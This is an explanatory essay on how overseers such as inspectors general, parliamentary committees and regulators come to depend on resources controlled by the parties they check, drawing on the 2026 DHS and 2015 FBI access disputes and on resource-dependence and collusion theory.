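# When overseers depend on resources controlled by those they oversee

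## What an overseer needs from those it oversees

An overseer is a person, body or AI model whose job is to judge, correct or stop another party. Examples include auditors, regulators, courts, parliamentary committees and people who test AI systems. The overseen party is the person, organisation or AI system they check. An overseer needs money, information, access, expertise, tools, and permission to go on working. The overseen party often controls some of these. Organisation theorists call this resource dependence, which means needing something that another party controls and that is hard to get elsewhere. People have long disagreed about how much it damages oversight.

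### A right to the records without the means to compel them

The inspector general of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) audits the department and investigates crimes connected with it. The office has strong powers on paper. Under *Title 5—Government Organization and Employees* of the United States Code, an inspector general has a right to "timely access to all records" of the department, and can choose staff and put witnesses under oath. The head of the department generally may not stop an audit or investigation, according to the text of the Inspector General Act published by the housing department's inspector general's office (HUD OIG).

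The clause on subpoenas is weak because it doesn't let an inspector general compel a federal agency to hand over documents. An inspector general can subpoena a contractor's records and go to a federal court if the contractor refuses, but must use "procedures other than subpoenas" to get documents from a federal agency. When an agency unreasonably refuses, the inspector general reports the refusal to the head of the department, who may be responsible for it.

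On 2 March 2026 the DHS inspector general, Joseph Cuffari, wrote to Congress that DHS had "systematically obstructed" his office, and he listed eleven denials of access. Senator Gary Peters (2026) attached the letter to one of his own. DHS may lawfully refuse the inspector general access only if another statute expressly names him and limits his access, or if the Secretary restricts records or ends a project in national security and similarly sensitive matters and gives him her reasons in writing. According to Cuffari, the department had relied on neither ground. The immigration enforcement agency, ICE, had cut off a database that his auditors had used for about ten years. In one criminal investigation, the department offered access on conditions that would have forced his staff to reveal details of the case to people possibly connected with the allegations.

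The department disputed this. Its general counsel wanted more justification for each request and objected to "fishing expeditions", a phrase Cuffari quoted and rejected. The Secretary, Kristi Noem, denied blocking investigations, The Hill reported, and Cuffari's office replied by restating its right of access. Whether a right to records includes a standing connection to the databases that hold them is probably a real legal question, but the person who receives complaints about refusals can have a stake in the answer. Later that month, after Noem had left office, two senators, Welch and Blumenthal (2026), asked Cuffari whether the lack of cooperation was affecting any inquiry into her own approval of no-bid advertising contracts.

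### The kinds of input

Cuffari's dispute was mostly about information and access, but other inputs matter as much. Britain's Intelligence and Security Committee, a group of parliamentarians that oversees the intelligence agencies, helps illustrate them.

- Money: the Cabinet Office controls the British committee's staff and resources, although the committee oversees substantial parts of the Cabinet Office, as it complained in its *ISC Annual Report 2023–2025 Press Notice* (2025).
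- Information: the US airport security agency sent Cuffari's auditors extracts from a database they could not enter, and they had no way to validate what was in them.
- Access: the DHS intelligence office refused to perform the formal briefing that would admit Cuffari to a classified programme, though the agency that owned the data had approved him.
- Expertise and tools: a British minister, Thomas-Symonds (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, declined to comment when asked whether the committee's funding covered legal advice from outside the government's own lawyers.
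- Permission to continue: the US President may remove inspectors general, and Donald Trump has fired nearly 20 of them, according to Newhouse (2026), in *Who watches the watchdogs?*.

An overseer can have enough of a resource without controlling it. Since a 2013 Act, the British committee had worked with 15.1 posts and a budget of £1.84 million. Lord Beamish (2026), in the debate *Lord Mandelson*, told the House of Lords that the budget had gone up after the committee met the Prime Minister, its first such meeting in ten years. In April 2026 the minister Dan Jarvis (2026), in *Intelligence and Security Committee*, confirmed that the Cabinet Office had agreed to the increase the committee requested. The increase eased the shortage, but the committee still depends on the Cabinet Office, which can refuse its next request. Beamish also described talks on moving the committee's staff out of the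 Cabinet Office, which bear more directly on this dependence.

The United States Code gives inspectors general partial protection against budget cuts by the departments they oversee. An inspector general's budget request goes through the head of the department, but the President must show Congress the original estimate beside the amount he proposes, so Congress can see any cut. If the proposal would substantially inhibit the office's work, Congress also receives the inspector general's comments.

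An overseer may also need permission to share what it finds. Cuffari's office tested airport screening with undercover teams. CBS News reported in *A security warning, buried* that DHS classified a key finding so tightly that only 13 named people could see it, and that sharing it with anyone else required the Secretary's written permission. The office had evidence that it could not get to the people who needed to act on it.

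### How dependence turns into power

The sociologist Richard Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, gave the standard account of why control over inputs matters. He objected to the habit of describing people or groups as powerful in general. Power, he argued, belongs to a relation, so "X has power" means nothing until one adds over whom. He defined the power of A over B as the amount of resistance on B's part that A could potentially overcome, and he set it equal to B's dependence on A:

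Pab = Dba

An overseer depends more on the party it oversees when it has a stronger want for the things that party controls. It depends less when it can easily get them elsewhere, taking into account the drawbacks of doing so. The overseer's resistance to that party is its readiness to press an inquiry or publish a finding that the party dislikes.

Emerson's equation gives only the direction of each effect. An overseer is more exposed when it needs more from those it oversees, and less exposed when it has more alternatives. Emerson left open how the two variables combine, which he called an empirical question, and offered no general way to measure either one.

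The word "potentially" also matters, because A's power becomes visible only when A demands something that B would rather not give. A calm relationship between overseer and overseen is therefore poor evidence that the overseer is free. Cuffari had never received a written notice from any Secretary invoking the power to end his projects. Yet in February 2026 a DHS official publicly stressed that the Secretary had that power, as Government Executive reported in *DHS implies it will stop certain oversight investigations, senator alleges* (2026). By March, Noem had asked Cuffari for a list of all his pending matters, including criminal investigations, so that she could consider which to terminate. An unused power can still affect what an overseer chooses to investigate. This makes Emerson's claim hard to test, because an overseer who holds back and one who finds nothing wrong can leave the same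 record.

Dependence is usually mutual. A company may need a licence or a clean audit as badly as its overseer needs documents, and Emerson wrote a second equation, Pba = Dab, for this reverse dependence. A's power advantage is Pab minus Pba. Two parties who need each other equally still have power over each other. Davis and Cobb (2009), in *Resource Dependence Theory*, give the example of General Motors, which could not readily find car bodies in volume elsewhere, and Fisher Body, which had no other buyer of that size.

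Emerson used the two equations to derive four ways to reduce an imbalance. In oversight, the overseer can care less about what the overseen party controls, perhaps by dropping an inquiry, or find another source for it. The overseen party can come to care more about what the overseer provides, such as a good public report, or lose its alternatives, as when a company can no longer shop around for a lenient auditor. Only some of these are good for the public, since dropping an inquiry also restores the balance.

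Emerson distinguished all four from "cost reduction", in which the weaker party changes its values so that meeting the stronger party's demands hurts less. For example, an inspector may gradually come to think the company's view of a rule is the sensible one. The inspector then depends on the company as much as before but no longer feels that dependence.

### Scoring an overseer's dependence

In *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik applied Emerson's idea to organisations. They named three conditions, which the education scholar Ozan Jaquette sets out in his lecture notes *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson's Theory of Power*. The first is the importance of the resource, meaning both its share of everything the organisation takes in and whether the organisation could carry on without it. The second is the holder's discretion over who gets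 the resource. Every organisation needs electricity, for instance, but the electricity company cannot simply refuse to sell it. The third is that few alternatives exist. An organisation is highly dependent when all three conditions hold.

Two hypothetical overseers each have a yearly budget of $10 million. Forty firms pay equal fees to fund one, and a single firm funds the other. Any of these firms may decline to renew at the end of the year.

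| Condition | Forty firms pay $250,000 each | One firm pays $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Importance: share of the budget | 2.5% per firm | 100% |
| Importance: can the overseer carry on without it? | Yes, with slightly fewer staff | No |
| Discretion: can the payer withhold it? | Yes, once a year | Yes, once a year |
| Alternatives | 39 other payers | None in place |
| Dependence on any one firm | Low | High |

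Small differences in the set-up change these scores a lot. If the forty firms bargain through one trade association, the association controls the whole budget and the first overseer looks much like the second. If the law fixes the single firm's fee and a court will enforce it, the firm loses its discretion and the second overseer depends on it far less for money, even though the firm is still the only payer.

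The table covers only money. To judge a particular firm, either overseer also needs evidence that comes almost entirely from that firm, and the other thirty-nine firms cannot supply its records. Spreading the fees across many firms doesn't change this, so information dependence, in which an overseer relies on those it oversees for the evidence it uses to judge them, needs separate treatment. Cuffari's office scores badly on information dependence despite its legal right to records. It needs the records and can seldom get them elsewhere, and because nobody enforces its right of access, the department can decide in practice whether to provide them.

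Pfeffer and Salancik described two studies of firms that sold to governments, which suggest that dependence changes behaviour. Israeli managers whose firms made a larger share of their sales to the government were willing to give up more profit to invest in a development area that the government had created. American defence contractors that depended more on government business replied more favourably to women seeking jobs, at a time when affirmative action law covered their hiring. Both results are correlations, and in both the government held the resource and the firms complied. Applying them to an overseer that depends on a firm is therefore an inference from the general theory.

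Davis and Cobb raise a further problem with the original evidence on mergers and shared directors, which compared industries rather than individual firms. For example, Pfeffer and Salancik reported how often competitors shared directors, even though American law had banned the practice since 1914. The pattern most likely came from industry categories so broad that they grouped soap makers with drug companies.

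The basic idea is much older than the theory. In *The Federalist 79*, a 1788 defense of the proposed US Constitution, Alexander Hamilton wrote that "a power over a man's subsistence amounts to a power over his will". He was writing about judges, who were paid by the legislatures whose laws they applied. The Constitution therefore lets Congress raise a judge's salary but not lower it while the judge is in office. Hamilton thought a fixed sum would not work because the value of money changes and judges may serve for life. He also noted that some state constitutions had promised judges "permanent" salaries, but in wording too loose to stop legislatures from evading the promise.

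In Pfeffer and Salancik's terms, the clause limits only Congress's discretion over the salary. The salary matters just as much to the judge and still comes from a single source. Congress can no longer use pay to punish a judge but can still use it to reward one, a gap that Hamilton did not discuss.

### Dependence, capture and bribery

An overseer's dependence on those it oversees may or may not lead to capture. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, complained that people diagnose capture far too readily, and they proposed a stricter definition, which the New Rambler Review quotes in *What Is Regulatory Capture?*. They consider regulation captured when the industry's intent and action direct it, consistently or repeatedly, away from the public interest and toward the industry's. A slightly wider definition is more useful for overseers in general. Oversight is captured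 when the overseen party's influence steadily diverts it from the public's interest to that party's own. This definition also covers an overseer that softens its findings because it fears a budget cut that nobody has threatened.

Either definition needs a standard for the public interest, and choosing one is the hard part. Carpenter, writing in ProMarket, suggested using the statutes that a legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. That gives investigators a standard, but it is little help where the industry wrote the statute.

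Carpenter and Moss's best example of a hasty diagnosis of capture involves an 1892 letter in which the lawyer Richard Olney advised a railroad president not to seek repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission. Olney argued that the older such a commission got, the more it would take the railroads' view. Scholars have quoted the letter ever since as proof that the railroads had captured the commission, but Carpenter and Moss point out that it shows only that an interested observer expected them to. Similarly, an overseer's dependence on the party it checks is a reason to expect capture and look for it, but not proof that it has happened.

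Cuffari's office clearly depended on the agencies it oversaw, but it still criticised them. In September 2026, FedScoop reported, the office published findings that weak account controls at Customs and Border Protection, one of the agencies that had refused it data, could let an attacker compromise the agency's network. The same month, it reported that dozens of immigration employees had stayed in sensitive posts despite security concerns, findings the department contested (Newhouse, 2026, *Dozens of federal immigration employees stayed in sensitive positions despite security concerns*). These reports are strong evidence that DHS had not captured the office, but they don't show what the auditors would have found in the databases they could not open. An overseer that is willing to criticise can still miss problems if it never receives the evidence.

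Bribery, a payment in return for a particular decision, is one route to capture. It can happen without dependence, as when a company pays off an inspector whose agency has ample funds and its own data. Dependence doesn't require anything illegal, since a department that trims a budget or is slow with a file may be within its rights. Capture can also be partial. In the conclusion to their book, Moss and Carpenter reject the older view that powerful firms inevitably buy or otherwise win over their regulators and that the public always loses.

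People who accept all of this still disagree about how much dependence matters. One view is that whoever controls an overseer's inputs controls the overseer, because formal authority (the recognised right to decide) counts for little without real authority (effective control over decisions). Others treat dependence as a design fault that rules on pay, selection and checking can repair, even where the overseer might collude by softening its findings in return for some benefit from the party it oversees. A third view is that some dependence is tolerable and useful, since an overseer that works closely with the party it checks may learn things that a more distant one would miss.

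## The view that whoever controls an overseer's inputs controls the overseer

Resource-dependence theorists expect an overseer to serve whoever supplies it, even if it is legally independent. The theory doesn't assume that overseers are weak or dishonest. Nienhüser (2008) recounts in *Resource Dependence Theory – How Well Does It Explain Behavior of Organizations?* that Pfeffer and Salancik cited studies in which a change of leader explained little of what organisations did compared with the circumstances they faced. If that carries over to oversight, replacing a timid inspector with a brave one will help less than changing who controls the files the inspector needs.

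George Stigler reached a similar conclusion in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971), where he argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and that it operates mainly for their benefit. Politicians need votes and money, and an industry with a lot at stake can supply both in exchange for favorable rules. Each consumer loses too little from a bad rule to bother finding out about it. On this account the regulator may need nothing from the industry, because the industry influences the politicians who write the regulator's mandate and set its budget.

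William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* studies legislatures that fund government bureaus. The legislature oversees the bureau and can reject its budget, but only the bureau knows what its services cost. Niskanen assumed that bureaus want large budgets and can offer their services as a single package, which the legislature must accept or reject as a whole.

Suppose a legislature values a first clinic at $10 million a year, a second at $9 million, and each further one at $1 million less, and each clinic costs $6.5 million a year to run. A legislature that knew the cost would fund four clinics, paying $26 million for something it values at $34 million. The bureau instead offers eight clinics for $52 million, or none. Eight clinics are worth $52 million to the legislature, so it is no worse off accepting than refusing. The bureau ends up twice as large and uses up the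 $8 million net benefit the legislature would have gained from four clinics, though the legislature's power over the budget has not changed. The result depends heavily on the all-or-nothing offer. A legislature that could demand separate prices for four, six and eight clinics, and check them, would fund only four.

### Four routes that need no bribe

Most obviously, the overseen party can threaten to take away money, access or a job if the overseer persists. Removing one overseer can also serve as a threat to everyone else in a similar post. John Roth, a former inspector general of Homeland Security, described such a case in the Project On Government Oversight's *Congress Should Reject Newest Attempt To Defang Watchdogs* (2026). President Trump fired the inspector general of the US foreign aid agency days after that office had reported on the harmful effects of his actions. Giving in to a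 threat can invite more of them because, as Nienhüser explained, other parties take past success as a sign that further pressure will work.

An overseer can hold back without being threatened, by guessing what would cause trouble and avoiding it. Roth thought the message of the firings to the remaining inspectors general was to "keep your head down". Danielle Brian, who ran the same campaign group, had earlier complained to Congress about long vacancies that left offices to acting heads. In *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian on "All Means All"*, she described these acting heads as "auditioning for the permanent job".

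It is hard to tell from output figures whether inspectors general are holding back out of fear. Those in Cabinet departments issued 15% fewer audits and a quarter fewer investigative reports in the first half of fiscal 2026 than in the same months of 2020 to 2024, according to Katz and Alms (2026) in *From Watchdogs to ‘Lapdogs’*. But the average Cabinet office had also lost 19% of its staff since the end of 2024, as Newhouse (2026) reported in *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval*, and the half-year included a 43-day government shutdown. The staff losses and the shutdown could explain most of the drop.

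Control can also come from selecting agreeable overseers before any inquiry starts. Pfeffer and Salancik thought that outsiders control organisations mainly by influencing who leads them, since powerful parties prefer leaders who resemble them and will preserve their power. Katz and Alms reported that Cheryl Mason was senior adviser to Doug Collins, the Secretary of Veterans Affairs, before Trump fired the department's inspector general and chose her for the post. Her previous job doesn't prove that she goes easy on Collins. But an overseer chosen for being agreeable needs no pressure later, so an investigator looking for threats or refusals would find none.

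Congress has slightly limited the President's choice of inspectors general. A 2022 law requires anyone the President names as an *acting* inspector general to have significant experience in the field, according to American Oversight's *Oversight Committee Advances Bill to Abolish CIGIE, a Loss for Accountability* (2026).

Delay means the overseer gets what it asked for too late to use it well. By then, the officials involved may have left, or the programme may have ended. The overseen party is safer delaying than refusing because it can keep promising that the files are coming. The US Senate's inquiry into the CIA's detention programme took longer because Senate staff received documents only after CIA contractors had read them.

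### How losing information shifts decisions

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole put the argument in mathematical form in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997). Their model describes a boss and a subordinate in a firm, but it also applies to an overseer and an overseen party. The two must choose among several projects, some of which would be disastrous for both, so neither will pick a project without knowing the facts about it. The overseer has the formal authority to decide. It learns the facts about the projects with probability E, and the overseen party independently learns them with probability e.

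An overseer that knows the facts chooses the project it likes best. If only the overseen party knows them, it proposes its own favourite, and the overseer accepts as long as their interests are close enough. If neither knows, nothing happens. The overseen party's proposal therefore decides the matter with probability

(1 − E) × e

Set e at 0.8 and let the overseer's chance of learning the facts fall from 0.6 to 0.2:

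| What happens | E = 0.6 | E = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| The overseer knows the facts and chooses for itself | 60% | 20% |
| Only the overseen party knows, and its proposal goes through | 32% | 64% |
| Neither knows, and nothing happens | 8% | 16% |

The overseen party's share of decisions doubles, although nobody's legal powers have changed. In the original model, E depends on how much effort the boss puts into finding out. In oversight, E also depends on the records, so a party that controls the records can lower E by withholding them.

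The example probably understates the shift because it holds e fixed. In Aghion and Tirole's model, the subordinate puts more work into its proposals when the boss is less likely to overrule them. If e rose to 0.9 as E fell to 0.2, the overseen party would decide 72% of the time. The boss also has less reason to investigate when the subordinate is well informed and wants similar things, so E can fall even if no one withholds documents.

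An uninformed overseer should refuse when it expects the proposal to be worse than doing nothing. Suppose the proposal brings a gain G if the two sides' interests match on this matter and a loss L if they don't, and the overseer puts the probability of a match at p. Accepting is worthwhile only if

pG > (1 − p)L, or p > L / (G + L)

If the possible loss is three times the possible gain, the overseer should refuse unless it is more than 75% sure that their interests match.

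Control over information gives an overseen party the most power when inaction suits that party, as it usually does in audits and investigations. An inspector general who lacks the records usually makes no finding, and the department carries on as before. Refusing to act works better for a drug regulator, which can keep a drug off the market if the company doesn't supply convincing trial data.

### The dispute over FBI records

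The Justice Department's inspector general oversees the FBI. In 2010 the FBI began to restrict or delay his office's access to records that specific laws keep confidential, including grand jury testimony and intercepted communications, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Justice Department watchdog says it is being blocked from obtaining key records* (2015). The Inspector General Act of 1978 gave him access to all the department's records, but the FBI held that the act did not override those laws.

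Michael Horowitz, the inspector general, told Congress in a September 2014 statement that the FBI's objections had caused "significant delays" to a report on how the department used the material witness law in terrorism cases. The law allows the government to detain people as witnesses.

Congress first tried to settle the matter in the spending law for 2015. Section 218 barred the department from using its funds to deny the inspector general timely access, except where the 1978 Act expressly limited that access. Within days of hearing about section 218, the Drug Enforcement Administration, another of the department's agencies, agreed to produce an email (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2015). The FBI kept to its position, and by June 2015 the office had sent Congress four letters reporting the FBI's failure to comply. Both agencies belonged to the same department and faced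 the same inspector general and the same law, so his dependence on them for records can't explain why they responded differently.

According to a later Justice Department memorandum, in April 2015 the department had created a procedure that let officials disclose the protected records for qualifying investigations. The procedure gave the inspector general some of what he needed, but only with the department's permission, and the department could change the terms.

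The department's own lawyers, in the Office of Legal Counsel, decided the legal question. Their opinion, *Access of Department of Justice Inspector General to Certain Information* (2015), concluded that officials could disclose wiretap, grand jury and credit information for "many, but not all" of the inspector general's reviews. It found that neither the 1978 Act nor section 218 overrode the secrecy rules. The opinion took 14 months, according to von Spakovsky and Seibler's *The Obama Administration’s Defiance of Inspectors General*, a hostile account from the conservative Heritage Foundation. The legal argument had some force, since grand jury and wiretap secrecy protects witnesses and people whose calls the government has recorded. But the opinion left the department to judge which of the inspector general's reviews qualified. According to The Intercept's *Justice Department Watchdog Complains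 He's Curbed* (2015), Horowitz's office objected that this put the department "in the position of deciding whether to give the OIG access".

The opinion soon had a practical effect. Less than two weeks after the department published it, Horowitz told a Senate hearing that the FBI had just sent redacted records for a review of its use of bulk telephone data, according to The Intercept's *Justice Department Watchdog Fears Redaction Creep Will Obstruct Oversight* (2015).

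Other inspectors general already supported him. In August 2014, 47 of them had written to Congress about agencies that refused them documents, including the Peace Corps and the Environmental Protection Agency (The Washington Times, 2015). In August 2015 their council wrote again, warning that the opinion "sharply curtails" the authority of the Justice Department's inspector general (CIGIE, 2015).

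Congress then passed a more explicit spending clause. This time the department's Office of Legal Counsel accepted, in *Effect of Appropriations Rider on Access of DOJ Inspector General*, that the department "may (and must)" disregard the secrecy limits for the rest of that fiscal year. The Inspector General Empowerment Act of December 2016 made the change permanent and extended it to other departments. Joseph Cuffari relied on this Act ten years later when he claimed a right to Homeland Security's records.

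### The council's money

The council that had supported Horowitz, the Council of the Inspectors General on Integrity and Efficiency (CIGIE), lost its funding in autumn 2025. Congress created the council in 2008 to train inspectors general's staff, set standards and examine complaints against inspectors general. It had only 34 permanent staff. Its money was in a fund that doesn't expire at the end of the year, but the council can't spend it until the White House budget office releases it. That office works for the President, who is also in charge of the departments that inspectors general check.

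On 26 September 2025 the administration told the council that it would release no money for the fiscal year starting in October, according to Nextgov's *Trump administration resumes funding for inspectors general hub after previously blocking it* (2025). MeriTalk's *Trump Administration Halts Funding for Federal Watchdog Council* quotes a budget office spokesperson as saying that inspectors general had "become corrupt, partisan, and in some cases, have lied to the public". The office publicly cited the overseers' conduct as its reason for cutting off their shared services.

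When the council closed, at least 15 inspectors general's websites with whistleblower hotlines went offline because the council hosted them. The form for reporting misconduct by inspectors general also went offline, according to three campaign groups that sued the budget office in December. In Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2025), the groups put the withheld money at roughly $28 million. That is a small part of federal spending, but many offices had come to depend on the services it paid for.

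Within days, two senior Republican senators, Susan Collins and Chuck Grassley, asked the budget office to reverse the decision. In mid-November the office released $4,287,000, about 15% of the total, to cover the council until 30 January 2026, and announced a review of the council's activities. The money restored the central websites, but because it covered only ten weeks and came with a review, the council needed the budget office's approval again almost immediately.

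Some money evidently continued to reach the council, since it was still operating in September 2026, when American Oversight described its training work and its role in setting standards. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Public Employees for Environmental Responsibility v. Office of Management and Budget* (2025) lists the lawsuit as ongoing. The larger threat now is a bill that would abolish the council and give its duties to the budget office. A House committee approved it before the August recess, but by late September the full House had not scheduled a vote.

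Supporters of the bill have an argument that doesn't depend on hostility to oversight. They cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, that the council often missed requirements when it investigated alleged misconduct by inspectors general (Newhouse, 2026, *Inspector general group would be axed under new House GOP bill*). That finding may justify reforming the council, but it is a poor reason to give the work to an office that has already cut off the council's funding over what inspectors general said. In November, Lerner (2026) wrote in *The identity crisis threatening federal watchdogs* that the wider debate over how to fix the system was reaching a critical point.

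### Emerson's remedies

People who hold this view want to change the overseer's dependence through the four ways of reducing an imbalance that Emerson called "balancing operations". They don't expect much from simply declaring an overseer independent.

An overseer can sometimes withdraw, his term for wanting the resource less, without dropping the inquiry, by designing an audit around public data. Finding other suppliers worked for some of the council's services. When its websites failed, many inspectors general set up temporary ones, and Democrats on the House Judiciary Committee hosted hotlines on their own page. The FBI's files are much harder to get from another supplier.

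Inspectors general used a coalition, another of Emerson's operations, in the dispute over records. An agency facing one complaining inspector general can wait for a more agreeable successor, but it has fewer options when 47 complain together. The bill to abolish the council therefore matters more than the council's size suggests. Roth, who ran the Homeland Security office during the dispute over the 2015 opinion, said the council had given inspectors general "a unified voice" in disputes over access.

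The remaining operation is to give the stronger party status. A department that wants public credit for a clean audit has a reason to cooperate with its auditor, but the auditor may start praising the department to keep getting its files.

### How well the view stands up

The theory has good statistical support, but mostly on other questions. Drees and Heugens (2013), in *Synthesizing and Extending Resource Dependence Theory*, combined the results of many earlier studies and found that organisations respond to dependence by forming alliances and joint ventures, sharing board members and merging, and that these arrangements tend to increase their autonomy and legitimacy. This is decent evidence that organisations notice dependence and try to manage it. But it is little help in judging whether a dependent overseer softens its findings, because arrangements such as mergers and shared board members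 aren't available to an inspector general who oversees the FBI.

The theory also doesn't explain when an overseer will give in to pressure and when it will resist, which is the question that matters most for oversight. Pfeffer and Salancik described many ways an organisation can respond to pressure, including compliance, evasion and finding new suppliers. Nienhüser, who judged the theory well confirmed overall, noted that they gave examples of these responses but no systematic account of when each one occurs. As a result, supporters can make the view fit opposite outcomes. If Horowitz had stopped asking for grand jury records, a supporter could have cited his silence as proof of the FBI's power. He fought instead, and a supporter can call that a balancing operation. To be testable, the view would have to predict that overseers report less when the party they oversee controls their inputs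 than similar overseers do when someone else controls them.

Stigler's claim has a better record of making predictions, though the results are mixed. He found that American states in the early 1930s tended to set higher weight limits for trucks where farmers relied on them, and lower limits where trucks competed more closely with railroads. But Congress deregulated airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1980 over the objections of most of the large firms concerned, which had benefited from rules that kept competitors out. Those firms therefore did not fully control their regulation.

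Horowitz's success is the best evidence against the strong form of the view. The FBI controlled the records throughout, yet he kept publishing, complained openly and got the law changed. He could do this because the FBI didn't control everything he needed. Congress could hear his complaints, shared his interest in the records and had power over the department's budget. The view is more plausible when it considers all of an overseer's suppliers and allies, not only the party it checks.

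Even so, the win took six years, during which the FBI could delay reviews with few consequences for itself. The 2016 Act was written to stop agencies from refusing inspectors general access to records. It settled what inspectors general may see, but it left the records with the agencies and gave inspectors general no power to subpoena them, so Homeland Security could still refuse Cuffari a database in 2026.

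## The view that rules on pay, selection and checking can repair oversight

Economists who study incentives agree that dependence is dangerous, but see it as a flaw in the terms on which overseers work. An overseer deciding whether to soften a finding weighs what they would lose by being honest against what they would gain by staying silent. Whoever writes the overseer's contract can change both amounts, without finding braver overseers or waiting for the overseen party to become more cooperative.

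Jean Tirole set out the basic model in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986). In *Jean Tirole* (2014), a survey that accompanied his Nobel prize, the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the paper as the first formal game-theoretic analysis of collusion in organisations. Collusion here includes unspoken arrangements as well as explicit deals.

### Three parties and a piece of evidence

The model has a principal, a supervisor and an agent. The principal, such as a legislature or a group of shareholders, wants to know something about the agent but lacks the time or skill to find out. The supervisor is the overseer and the agent is the overseen party. Events run in this order:

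1. The principal announces what it will pay the supervisor for each possible report.
2. The agent learns a fact about itself that it would rather hide, such as that its costs are lower than it admits.
3. The supervisor investigates and either finds proof of the fact or finds nothing.
4. The agent, knowing what the supervisor found, can offer it something in return for silence.
5. The supervisor hands over the proof or says that it found nothing, and the principal pays.

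The proof is "hard" evidence, which means that the supervisor can hide it but can't forge it. The supervisor can therefore lie only by saying that the search failed. An honest supervisor's search sometimes does fail, so the principal can't tell from the report alone whether the supervisor is lying.

Let S be the agent's gain if the proof stays hidden. The agent will pay up to S for silence, but some of the value disappears on the way. Cash exposes both sides to prosecution, and an official would usually prefer the price of a lavish dinner to the dinner. If a share k of whatever the agent spends reaches the supervisor, the agent's best offer is worth kS. The supervisor reports truthfully if its extra reward for producing the proof, R, is at least as large:

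R ≥ kS

Suppose the agent gains 100 from the supervisor's silence, and 60% of any side payment reaches the supervisor. The principal must then offer the supervisor a reward of at least 60 for telling the truth. If the reward were only 50, the agent could pay 90, of which the supervisor would receive 54. The supervisor would get 4 more than the reward, and the agent would keep 10. At a reward of 60, no side payment can make both of them better off.

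The best argument for this approach is that the principal can often easily outbid the agent. A factory that saves 100 by skipping a repair may expose its neighbours to damage worth 1,000. The factory will never pay more than 100 for silence, while learning about the skipped repair is worth far more to everyone else. The principal also pays only when the supervisor produces proof. If the supervisor does so one year in five, a reward of 60 costs 12 a year on average.

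When the principal sets the reward high enough, nobody pays a bribe, so observed bribery is a poor measure of the problem. Tirole called it the "tip of the iceberg" because the larger part of the problem consists of the rules and policies that organisations adopt to prevent collusion.

### When the agent can also take things away

Tirole's condition counts what the agent can give the supervisor. A dependent supervisor must also consider what the agent can withdraw. As an illustration that goes beyond Tirole's paper, suppose the agent supplies inputs worth 50 to the supervisor, perhaps next year's contract or a login to a database, and will withdraw them after a damaging report. Call their value W. Silence now brings the supervisor 60 and saves it 50, so the condition becomes

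R ≥ kS + W

and the reward must be at least 110. That is more than the agent's entire gain from silence, which could never happen with bribes alone because k can't exceed 1. If perfect enforcement of the bribery laws reduced k to zero, the principal would still have to pay 50. A successful threat is also cheaper for the agent than a bribe, since the agent never has to carry it out. The pressure on Joseph Cuffari, the Homeland Security inspector general, was of this sort.

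In *Monitoring and Collusion*, Daron Acemoglu (1994) modelled a version of this threat in which the agent pays no bribe. In the model, an auditor checks a company manager who wants every project to continue, including those that shareholders would close if they knew the facts. The auditor earns more from this client than she could elsewhere, so she hides bad news to keep the work.

A manager's threat to replace the auditor works only if there are other believable reasons for dismissing her. Otherwise, shareholders could take her dismissal as a sign that she had found something, which would defeat the manager's purpose. Acemoglu therefore concluded that giving auditors additional tasks makes collusion easier. He also found collusion more likely where audit firms face less competition and where the auditor is subordinate to the person she checks. Her choice can depend on what she expects other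 auditors to do, presumably because the threat to replace her has little force if her successor would be just as frank.

Acemoglu's model also counts against paying overseers a bonus for bad news. A simple model with enforceable bribes implies that an auditor's pay should depend on her report, but real auditors seldom work on such terms. They mostly receive fees that don't vary with their findings, and they face lawsuits if they miss something. Acemoglu thought this made sense. A bonus makes the job more valuable and so more painful to lose, whereas a legal penalty for silence doesn't. If silence leads to a penalty F with probability q, the condition is

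R ≥ kS + W − qF

A one-in-four chance of a penalty of 200 lowers the necessary reward from 110 to 60. Once the expected penalty, qF, reaches 110, the supervisor needs only a flat fee.

*Collusion in Hierarchical Agency* (Kofman and Lawarree, 1993) found that a harsher punishment for the manager raises the bribe he may offer the auditor, and with it the cost of preventing collusion. If a new law raised the manager's gain from silence from 100 to 200, the largest bribe he could offer would rise from 60 to 120. A legislature that responds to a scandal by raising fines on companies may therefore make its inspectors easier to corrupt, unless it also raises the inspectors' rewards or penalties.

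### Reducing what the agent has to gain

Tirole and Jean-Jacques Laffont applied the model to regulatory agencies in *The Politics of Government Decision-Making* (1988), a working paper that became a journal article in 1991. The paper placed an agency between Congress and a firm with a monopoly. It used "bribe" loosely, to include friendships, future jobs and even a firm's decision not to criticise the agency in public. Laffont and Tirole quoted J. Ronald Fox, a former assistant secretary of defense, who thought that being strict with military contractors might hurt an officer's chances of a second career with one.

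Their main advice was to reduce S, the firm's stake in what the agency reports. A simplified example helps to show where the stake comes from. A firm must supply 15 units. Its managers can cut the cost of each unit by e dollars, through effort that they value at e²/2 dollars. The firm has either good or bad technology, and with good technology each unit costs $10 less before any effort. If Congress doesn't know which it is, it must offer terms that a firm with bad technology can accept, including payment for effort e. A firm with good technology can accept the same terms, reach the same cost with 10 fewer units of effort and keep the difference:

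S = e²/2 − (e − 10)²/2 = 10e − 50

This formula holds as long as e is at least 10. The efficient level of effort is 15, where cutting the unit cost by one more dollar saves $15 and costs the managers $15 in effort. At that level S is 100. If Congress asks a firm with bad technology for an effort of only 10, S falls to 50, and the reward the agency needs, leaving threats aside, falls from 60 to 30. But when the technology is bad, the savings net of the managers' effort also fall, from $112.50 to $100. Whether the change is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely the firm is to have good technology.

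In practice this means a contract closer to "cost-plus", under which the government covers whatever the firm spends. Such contracts give firms little reason to economise, but the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences pointed out that they may be a sensible response to the threat of capture.

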